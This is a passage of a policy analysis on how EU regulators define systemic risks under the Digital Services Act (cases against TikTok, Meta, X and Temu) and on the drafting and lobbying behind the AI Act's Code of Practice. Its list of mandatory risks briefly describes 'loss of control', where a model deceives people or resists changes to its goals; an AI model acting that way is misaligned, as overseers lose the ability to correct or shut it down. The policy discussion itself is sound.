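In March 2024, about ten weeks before the European Parliament elections, the Commission published election guidelines. It recommended that designated services set up a team for each election, use their recommender systems to limit the spread of disinformation, label AI-generated content clearly and review afterwards what had worked. A company could choose other measures if it could show they were equally effective. In practice, a company that did not think disinformation was a serious risk now had to explain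 why.

The code gained legal weight in February 2025, when the Commission and the Board for Digital Services accepted it as a code of conduct under the DSA. Since July 2025, auditors have had to check whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Commission can count participation as a way of reducing risk. X left the code in 2023 and does not have to rejoin, but Recital 104 of the DSA allows the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to take part when it decides whether a company has broken the law.

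Many of the code's commitments concern false content and the people who spread it or profit from it, which fits the "bad actor" account that companies prefer. The Commission has therefore made disinformation harder for companies to ignore, but has left them considerable freedom to describe where it comes from.

The Commission has also opened formal proceedings that cover disinformation or political manipulation against X in December 2023, Meta in April 2024 and TikTok in December 2024, the last after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. But the fines on X and Temu and the 2026 findings on TikTok's feed and Meta's adverts were not based on disinformation. The Commission originally suspected Meta of failures on both deceptive advertising and disinformation, but its December 2026 findings covered only the advertising.

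Differences in how easily harm can be proved probably explain much of this. Fraud is illegal and investigators can count fraudulent adverts, whereas most disinformation is lawful and researchers still dispute its effects. Regulators can base a guideline on a plausible danger, but they need stronger evidence for a fine because the company can challenge it in court.

### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed. According to its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a person interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

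TikTok had already identified this risk in its 2025 assessment, which Isola examines closely, and called it "Concentrated Content". The company conceded that recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm their well-being even if every video complies with its rules. TikTok and the Commission therefore agree that the risk exists, but disagree about how serious it is, what causes it and whether the safeguards work.

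TikTok put Concentrated Content into a wider category, "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It scored the category only as a whole, with medium-high severity, "likely" probability and "medium" risk remaining after safeguards, so readers can't tell how much of the risk comes from the recommender system or whether it is greater for a 14-year-old than for an adult. For adults, TikTok wrote that risks may arise from "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which attributes part of the risk to users.

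TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that breaks up runs of videos on themes that are acceptable once but may do harm when repeated. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the software allows. To support its "medium" score, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that those numbers are irrelevant to dispersion, which deals with videos that TikTok leaves online. For example, they don't show whether the feed keeps offering videos about loneliness to a teenager who has already watched several.

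The Commission examined what TikTok's feed shows. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), which draws on a briefing by officials, reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and also used internal documents and data. They concluded that dispersion does too little, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Commission's full press release, explains that the button fails because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's stated wish to see less of something.

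A person who lingers on a distressing video therefore gets more of the same, even after asking for less. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. One official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model". The Commission attributes the risk to ranking videos by engagement, whereas TikTok had described it as a side effect that its safeguards mostly contained.

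TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, and for now only TikTok may inspect the file. Analysing videos can show how repetitive a feed is, but not by itself how much harm the repetition does, so the findings depend heavily on the psychiatric evidence. The Commission also shares a difficulty with TikTok, since it can't find that there is too much repetition without some idea of how much is acceptable.

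TikTok may have had the means to measure the effect itself. Martin mentions a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which said that TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive design changes meant to reduce repeated exposure. Comparing these users with those who received the changes would give much better evidence of whether the changes work than counting deleted videos.

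Earlier findings had already widened TikTok's account of health risks, which had once limited public health to medical misinformation. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It thereby told TikTok that compulsive use is a risk and which data would help to measure it.

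### Meta's scam advertisements

Meta had also named the risk before the Commission did. In its 2024 assessments of Facebook and Instagram, it added a category called "Deceptive and Misleading" to the areas listed in Article 34. Most platforms only subdivided the listed areas. Meta's category covers behaviour and content meant to deceive or defraud people, usually for personal gain.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done little more than name the risk from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) estimates that millions of these advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU. It says that Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable the risk was, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports.

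The Commission also expected Meta to study particular tactics. Its main example is an advert that uses AI-generated or manipulated content to make it seem that a public figure has made money from an investment. People who click on it typically reach a fraudulent page that may ask for their payment details. The Commission treats AI impersonation here as a known method of fraud that a careful assessment would have examined, not as a separate systemic risk. This expectation is far more specific than anything in Article 34.

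The Commission also alleges that Meta failed to adapt its measures against fake accounts that post scam adverts in large numbers, often automatically, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It suggests verifying advertisers, training human reviewers and exchanging warnings with banks.

These proposals move the source of the risk closer to the company. Meta's category describes people who deceive, and most of its users would probably agree with that description. But adverts reach those users because Meta sold the space, and a company can ask a paying customer for identification much more easily than it can vet everyone who writes a post. The Commission makes a strong case that users were exposed to scam adverts, though billions of impressions do not show how many people lost money. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly"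 rejects the findings and says it fights scams and the criminals behind them.

Both cases limit the advantage companies gain from describing risks first. TikTok and Meta chose the names and categories, but the Commission then used the companies' own words as evidence that they knew about a problem and had done too little. A company that responded by admitting fewer risks would not necessarily be safer, because leaving out a risk can also breach Article 34.

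### What X left out

The Commission's investigation of Grok may soon show how big that gamble is for X. The Commission opened it in January 2026, after users had made the chatbot undress people, including children, in photographs, and it was still open in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's first three risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" with adequate controls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced at least 23,000 such images.

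The legal dispute is about what counts as part of a service. Article 34 covers risks from a service "and its related systems". Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to assess it. If the Commission agrees, companies will find it harder to add a chatbot to a platform and disclaim responsibility for its risks. The question is different for ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine in its own right.

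The only fine X has received so far does not settle this. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that regulators considered X's blue checkmarks a deceptive design that could expose people to scams. The decision concerned the DSA's transparency rules, not the systemic-risk provisions in Articles 34 and 35, although exposure to scams may sound like a systemic risk. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Meanwhile, the Commission has accepted corrective measures from X, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

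### The first fine for a poor risk assessment

The Commission has issued a final decision on Article 34 in a case against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace. On 28 May 2026 it fined the company €200 million for failing to identify, analyse and assess the risk of illegal products (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the case opened in 2024 and the preliminary findings came in July 2025. The Commission had test shoppers search the site and concluded that people in the EU were very likely to come across illegal items.

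Temu based its 2024 assessment largely on general information about online retail, with little evidence about its own service. According to Sarah K, Temu also failed to examine whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. In a statement published by EUbusiness, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the assessment lacked specificity and solid evidence.

This standard could apply to any risk. A video platform that assesses polarisation by citing academic literature, without measuring its own feed, makes much the same mistake as Temu. But the Commission chose an easy subject for its first fine under Article 34. Inspectors can determine whether a baby toy meets safety rules, and nobody has to decide what good civic discourse looks like. The decision establishes how thorough an assessment has to be, but adds little on what counts as harm in the vaguer areas.

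It also concerns assessment rather than mitigation. The Commission's complaints under Article 35 that TikTok's and Meta's safeguards are ineffective were still preliminary in early December 2026.

After a decision of this kind, the company again writes the first account of its risks, but under stricter requirements. In October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work and examine whether its recommender systems spread illegal goods. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

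### National coordinators

Digital Services Coordinators can't enforce Articles 34 and 35 against designated services. They can send the Commission complaints and evidence, ask it to look into a suspected breach, advise it through the Board and enforce some of the DSA's other rules themselves.

Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, is best placed to do this because Meta, TikTok, X and Google all have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Users complain to the coordinator in their own country, which can pass the complaint on to Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator supported the investigation of TikTok, and the Commission lists complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators among its sources on Meta's scam adverts. The other sources include public evidence, internal documents and Meta's replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the complaints changed the case. BEUC, the European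 consumer organisation, says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that it had also sent evidence and asked the Commission to move faster.

The Irish regulator also runs its own cases. In November 2025 it began investigating whether X lets users appeal properly against moderation decisions. Providing appeals is a duty to individual users rather than a systemic risk as the law defines it, but such a case can produce evidence about how moderation works that is also relevant to freedom of expression.

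Germany's coordinator is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy, telecommunications and the post. Few of the biggest social platforms have their EU base in Germany, so the regulator has less direct access to them and has had to use less formal methods. In January 2025, before the federal election, it ran a "stress test" in which large platforms worked through how they would respond to hypothetical cases of manipulation. The exercise had no legal force, but whoever writes the scenarios chooses what the companies prepare for. A company that rehearses its response to a deepfake of a candidate is likely to treat such deepfakes as an election risk afterwards.

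The coordinators act together in the Board, where each member state has one vote and the Commission is a non-voting chair. The Commission consults the Board after issuing preliminary findings, as it is now doing over Meta, but does not have to follow its advice.

### The Board's yearly report

The yearly report that Article 35(2) requires gives the Board the most room to describe systemic risks in its own words. It is supposed to cover the most prominent and recurrent risks and best practices for reducing them. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute in Berlin concluded that the first edition, from 2025, mostly compiles what others had already written.

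The Board lists in detail the company documents it used. For contributions from NGOs and academics, some of which it had invited, it says only that it used the best information available. It provides no full bibliography, and readers usually can't trace a statement about a risk to its source.

The Board's list of risks follows the four areas of Article 34 in order. For illegal content, it broadly adopts the subdivisions that platforms use, such as terrorist content, hate speech, child sexual abuse material and breaches of copyright. Under civic discourse, elections and public security, it adds two subjects that the law does not mention: how people treat public figures online, and false information that spreads during or after crises and disasters. The Board attributes both additions to unnamed companies and NGOs.

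These additions are small, but they change the working meaning of systemic risk. A company that reads the report now has a reason to include false rumours about floods or earthquakes in its next assessment, even though such disasters have no obvious connection with elections. The Board doesn't identify who raised the subject, so outsiders can't tell whether an NGO persuaded it or platforms were already tracking such rumours.

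Watolla's main objection is that the Board does not establish which risks are prominent or recurrent, or how they vary between countries. That would have been difficult because the platforms rate risks differently. For severity, Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five, while Google publishes no scale. Facebook put child sexual abuse material in tier 5, hate speech in tier 4 and breaches of intellectual property in tier 2, then reported that all three are in tier 2 after safeguards. Pinterest gave illegal content a single rating, which falls from medium to low after safeguards. To rank the risks, the Board would have had to rescore them itself or require a common scale.

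The Board also lists safeguards without judging whether they work, and expressly declines to say whether any company complies with the law. Watolla considers this a failure to meet the DSA's requirement to identify best practices. The motive may be legal. The Commission chairs the Board while investigating several of the same companies, and a company accused of inadequate safeguards could cite an official report that praised them. But the report then includes the companies' claims untested, which helps explain why Liberties and EPD found it so close to the platforms' own account.

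Watolla's criticism that the Board covered only harms that have already happened, and ignored foreseeable ones, looks mistaken. As evidence, she quotes the statement that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". On its face, this means that the Board does not claim the risks it lists have led to actual harm.

The Board and the Commission published a second report in July 2026, according to Civility Bureau's *Towards Continuous Intelligence on Online Risks* (2026). The Board has said that successive editions will eventually show which risks recur from year to year. That will work only if the Board describes risks consistently and explains when it adds or drops one.

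### Too political or too timid

Some critics accuse the Commission of using the DSA to police political speech, and others of barely using it.

The charge of overreach stems largely from letters by Thierry Breton, the commissioner who oversaw the DSA until September 2024. In October 2023, days after the Hamas attack on Israel, Breton wrote publicly to the heads of X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube's parent company about illegal content and disinformation on their services. He gave Elon Musk, the owner of X, 24 hours to reply. Digital rights groups objected that the letters treated disinformation as if the DSA handled it the same way as illegal content. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton wrote to Musk again to warn about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission then said it had not agreed to the timing or wording.

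A letter like this can define a risk faster than any other tool, but it has the fewest safeguards, because the company gets no access to a file and has no decision to challenge in court. The August letter was especially hard to defend because it linked the law to a particular political conversation that had not yet happened. The October letters at least concerned material that was already circulating, and the Commission sent X a formal request for information within days.

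The formal cases give the charge less support. The Commission fined X over transparency and Temu over illegal goods, and it accuses Meta of tolerating fraud. The findings on TikTok come closer to regulating speech, because all the videos in question are lawful. Officials stress that they don't want any of them removed. But a ranking system largely determines what people see, so a regulator that limits how often a lawful theme may recur affects what reaches them. This is easier to accept because the Commission wants users' stated preferences to count for more and does not ask TikTok to promote or suppress a point of view.

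There is more evidence that the Commission has been timid. Companies' duties began in August 2023, and the first fine for a poor risk assessment came 33 months later. Temu's €200 million fine would be the legal maximum for a company with a turnover of about €3.3 billion, and its owner, PDD Holdings, takes in many times that. In September 2026, Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* reported calls for a separate agency to handle enforcement. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can hope to achieve on disinformation or addictive design if it fails to act effectively over sexual images of children, which are plainly illegal. She also notes that the US administration is pressing the EU to scale back enforcement.

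The Commission can answer that it had to learn how to test these systems. Officials told Martin they had spent two and a half years building their investigative methods, and a weak case that collapsed in court would leave companies freer than before. Enforcement also sped up in 2026. Besides the fine on Temu and three sets of findings against TikTok, Sarah K reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment of how many children under 13 use Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary".

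Still, delay favours the company's version of the risk. The TikTok case, which includes an inquiry into rabbit holes, opened on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The case took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, during which TikTok continued to rate the risk for itself.

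## How the Code of Practice turned the AI Act's definition into a list

Under the DSA, companies described their risks first and the Commission responded, sometimes years later. The AI Act partly reversed that order. Before any model provider had a legal duty to assess systemic risks, thirteen experts chosen by the AI Office were already drafting the Code of Practice, which lists the risks every signatory must examine. The Code went through three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Discrimination was among the mandatory risks in the first two drafts but not in the third or the final text.

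### Why a voluntary text carries weight

Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Code turns the Act's duties for general-purpose models into working rules. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies, and the Code fills the gap until those standards exist. For the most capable models, the Code should cover the type, nature and sources of systemic risks, and ways to assess and manage them. Article 56 also requires the drafters to take international approaches into account.

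Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 obliges every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate such risks, without specifying which risks or how. Signatories can follow the Code, while any other provider has to devise its own method and convince the AI Office that it is good enough. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, therefore treats the Code as the default way to show compliance. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

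In *Taming systemic risk*, Torraco calls the Code "quasi-binding". That fairly describes the pressure to sign, but signing doesn't guarantee that a company is safe from enforcement. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the systemic-risk part of the final text, states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

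The experts had doubts about defining risks in a voluntary text. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, they pointed out that the Act's definition has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code. They therefore suggested that parts of their list might belong in AI Office guidelines instead, but the list stayed in the Code.

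### Who held the pen

The AI Office convened the process and selected the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. Its criteria were expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. It also gave them legal advice and organisational support. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including companies, industry associations, NGOs, copyright holders and academics, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

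The participants divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means and governing them inside companies. Nine of the thirteen experts led the three groups on systemic risk and wrote the chapter on it. The groups' chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

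Participants could comment, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what went into the text. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and just under four weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second. A company with a policy department in Brussels could respond in that time, but an NGO with one person on the subject could hardly read a draft, consult its members and propose alternative wording.

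Model providers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops, starting on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

### Four versions of the list

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories had to treat as systemic, and the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut the list to four. The table shows the list in each version. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

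| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks | Discrimination and other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may" identify more | Discrimination mandatory; privacy and surveillance optional; sexual abuse images left as an open question |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a second list | Discrimination mandatory; privacy, surveillance and sexual abuse images on the second list |
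| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Signatories must select others only if they are reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | All on the second list, for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must follow a set procedure to look for others | Examples that signatories must draw on in that procedure |

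Automated AI research is the use of models to speed up the development of further models. It disappeared as a separate risk after the first draft, but the experts kept it as part of the risk that people lose control. The second draft described discrimination in some detail, mentioning automated decisions about large numbers of people and models that pass illegal patterns on to many products, but excluding deliberate misuse. Three months later, instead of making discrimination part of another risk, the experts moved it to the second list, where a provider could more easily leave it out.

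In the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs gave two reasons for shortening the mandatory list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the other risks serious but better addressed through the AI Act's rules for finished AI systems, data protection law, the DSA, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies' market power.

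Manipulation remained a mandatory risk category throughout, but its definition kept changing. The first draft covered large-scale disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. The second dropped the word "disinformation" but still mentioned elections. The third was mainly about a model leading individuals, especially over a long exchange, to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. The final text covers the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions democratic processes again. Disinformation, which the Commission had persistently pushed as a concern under the DSA, never got its own entry, and "false content" is only one of many examples in the final text.

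No version of the Code included sexual images of children or of non-consenting adults in its list of mandatory risks. The first draft asked participants how to treat them in the list, and each later version put them among the other risks.

The second draft also explained how the experts had chosen the risks. Besides the Act's definition, they considered whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether providers, scientists or others had already shown that this could be done. These criteria are sensible for a text that companies have to apply within months, but they favour risks that companies and researchers close to them already study. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy, which are almost exactly the four risks in the final Code. So although outsiders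 wrote the list, providers still had some of the first-mover advantage that platforms have under the DSA. The third draft dropped the practical criteria but kept four of the five risks chosen partly on that basis.

### What the final text requires

Appendix 1 of the final chapter begins with five broad types of risk, one for each interest in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. It then specifies four risks that every signatory must assess:

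- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
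- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion described above, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

For signatories, the list settles whether these four risks count as "specific". A provider that has signed can't leave out cyberattacks on the grounds that older models could also help with them. The descriptions of the risks also suggest that the experts preferred something close to the reading about levels of risk, which Hacker and colleagues think prevails in the Act. The descriptions of CBRN and cyber offence refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the potential impact, and the description of manipulation refers to a significant gain in persuasive capabilities.

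The list also makes it clearer where AI-generated election deepfakes fit. A signatory must examine whether its model would let someone deceive voters on a large scale, regardless of what older models can do.

For all other risks, the provider follows these steps:

1. Compile a list of possible systemic risks of the five types. The provider must use information about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.
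2. Analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. Decide which of them are systemic risks that stem from the model.

Samwald and colleagues give examples that providers "will draw upon" in the first step, including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The provider then develops scenarios for every risk it has identified, including the four mandatory ones, and analyses how likely and severe each one is.

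The second step brings back the conditions in the Act's definition, including the word "specific", as three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. Six other characteristics support the case that a risk is systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or its reach, develop fast, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate damage. The sources of systemic risk include a model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias or hallucination) and its circumstances, such as the number of users or how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

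Suppose a new model tends to give lower ratings to job applications written in a minority dialect. Non-discrimination is among the examples, so the provider should put this risk on its initial list. In the second step, it would find that bias is a recognised source of risk and, if many recruitment firms build on the model, that the risk grows with reach. But if the provider's older models show the same bias, it may conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and end the analysis there. Another provider could conclude from the same results that the new model's much wider use makes the risk greater, and therefore specific to those capabilities.

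This is still stricter than the third draft, which required providers to select a further risk only if they could reasonably foresee it. Now every signatory must follow the procedure, and the Code explicitly lists reach among the supporting characteristics. But the company decides which risks to select, at least until the AI Office objects, and outsiders may never learn which ones it rejected. The second draft would have committed signatories to publish redacted versions of their risk frameworks and model reports. The third draft limited that to cases where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

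### Capabilities or rights

The changes to the list reflected a dispute about what makes a model dangerous. The capability-based view is that the Code should cover harms that the most advanced models newly make possible, such as helping an amateur develop a biological weapon. Supporters of the rights-based view want it to also cover familiar harms that become much larger when thousands of products depend on the same few models.

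Most of the industry's published arguments supported a narrow list. An industry position paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, proposes limiting the list to risks that companies can effectively reduce "at the model level". The concern is real, because whether a language model discriminates in recruitment depends partly on how the recruiter uses it, and the model provider may know nothing about that. But manipulation also depends heavily on who deploys a model and for what purpose, and it stayed on the list.

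The AI safety researchers among the chairs and vice-chairs reached a similar list for a different reason. They invoked the precautionary principle for systemic risks on which scientific data are still inadequate, a description that fits loss of control well. They also called for much stricter company testing for the listed risks than industry wanted. Andrews reports that safety advocates outside the drafting group, like civil society, complained that the drafters conceded too much to technology companies.

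The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, makes the fullest case for the rights-based view in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argues that the third draft applied two tests where one would be enough. A model had to be advanced enough to fall under the rules, and each risk then had to be specific to the model's advanced capabilities. CDT points out that Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as risks, and describes systemic risks as growing with reach as well as capability.

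The weakness of this argument is that the experts took the second requirement, including the word "specific", from the Act itself. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot delete part of it. CDT makes a stronger case that discrimination can pass the test. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The wider evidence on model size and bias is mixed, but at least this bias may get worse as models improve.

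CDT also argues that the draft departed from international practice, because the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. But that report uses "systemic" for the broad social effects of widespread AI use and covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control under other headings, so its categories can't show what the AI Act means by the word.

CDT's case is strongest where it disputes the claim that other laws would protect people's rights. The AI Act's rules on rights mostly apply to finished systems. A firm that builds a recruitment tool must manage its risks, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by providing technical information, and it can't retrain somebody else's model. It may not know that the model is biased, since the draft didn't require the model provider to pass on its measures for detecting bias.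 The DSA helps only if the model is part of a designated service, and platforms have said little about algorithmic harm in their own assessments. Data protection law applies to models case by case. A widely used model could therefore be biased without anyone having a clear duty under these laws to correct the bias at its source.

Several members of the European Parliament (MEPs) agreed with the rights organisations. In March 2025 a group that included negotiators of the Act warned the Commission's Henna Virkkunen about the third draft. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they feared serious disruption to the economy and democracy if the most powerful models discriminated, restricted information or spread illegal content. They urged her to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society from these risks.

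Open-source developers had more practical concerns. Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and change them, and the developer cannot see every use or withdraw the model. The first draft included an open question about how such providers could test their models in systems that others would build. The third draft dropped a duty to monitor models after retirement, partly because it seemed hard to carry out for open-weight models. But the Code also lists release strategies and the removal of safeguards as sources of risk, which burdens open models more than those that companies keep on their own servers.

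Not all of these developers opposed regulation. Arthur Mensch heads Mistral AI, a French company that releases many of its models' weights. He said in 2025 that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI.

### Did US firms have privileged access?

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accuse the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access through bilateral meetings and an exclusive view of the latest text. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until 2025, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. They know the subject well, but they provide no list of meetings and no document showing who received which version.

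The Commission's own timetable confirms part of the charge, since it includes a fourth round of provider workshops in March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that civil society had a single workshop, after the third draft, where organisers said that only minor changes were still possible. In the ordinary working groups, participants could not speak without an invitation or write to each other in a chat. They had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular.

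The workshops gave providers privileged access, and the biggest providers are American. European providers such as Mistral AI and Silo AI were also involved, however, and Corporate Europe Observatory found 15 US companies on the reported guest list, nearly half the total.

The Commission justified the workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". That is a good reason to ask them how long an evaluation takes or what they can safely disclose, but a much weaker one for giving them extra time with the drafters on which harms should count, because people a biased model would harm have at least as much to contribute on that question. The Commission also promised transparency about the workshops, but participants interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said they never received the minutes.

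The accusation about the text itself remains unproven. After the Code came out, five MEPs asked the Commission why most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft" when Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. The MEPs too were relying on what others had told them, as the word "reportedly" shows.

Whether access changed the Code is a separate matter. The campaign groups obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states, and the industry paper in the German register adds further demands. These can be compared with later versions of the text:

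| What companies asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Make discrimination optional (Google and Microsoft) | The third draft took it off the mandatory list; the final text kept it off but named non-discrimination as an example |
| Reduce public disclosure (industry paper) | The third draft limited publication to cases where it is necessary |
| Stop prescribing performance indicators (industry paper) | The third draft removed them |
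| Soften checks on the copyright status of data (Google and Microsoft) | The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Drop mandatory third-party risk assessment (industry paper) | The requirement survived, with exemptions |

Google and Microsoft used identical wording on discrimination, so they had evidently coordinated. The experts' next draft included the change the companies wanted. That sequence makes their influence plausible but doesn't prove it. The experts gave a legal reason for the change, which the Act's wording partly supports, and did not publish which submissions had persuaded them. They gave a different reason for dropping the performance indicators, which was to keep companies from working towards the numbers instead of safety.

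The last row shows that the companies' influence had limits. CDT acknowledges that the third draft strengthened the requirement for outside assessment. In the final text, a provider can avoid independent external evaluation only if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. Between March and July, the MEPs and NGOs also regained some of what they had lost on rights. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations on the Act, said they had secured important provisions, though he also signed the letter complaining about the final changes.

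The consultants who supported the AI Office were a less visible route for influence. They were the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Insiders told the campaign groups that these consultants helped to review or summarise the written comments. Wavestone had received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with most of the large US providers, and several of those providers were paying members of the think tank. Anyone who condenses hundreds of comments can affect which objections the drafters notice, though nobody has shown that the consultants distorted anything. A public-management professor whom the groups consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

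In June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had not responded to their criticism (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, which was true in terms of numbers. After publication, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still called the Code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. Virkkunen presented companies' involvement as an advantage, describing the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs.

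### Who signed and who refused

By early August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had judged the Code adequate. Twenty-six companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories were small firms with no model near the frontier, so the chapter on systemic risk meant little for them in practice.

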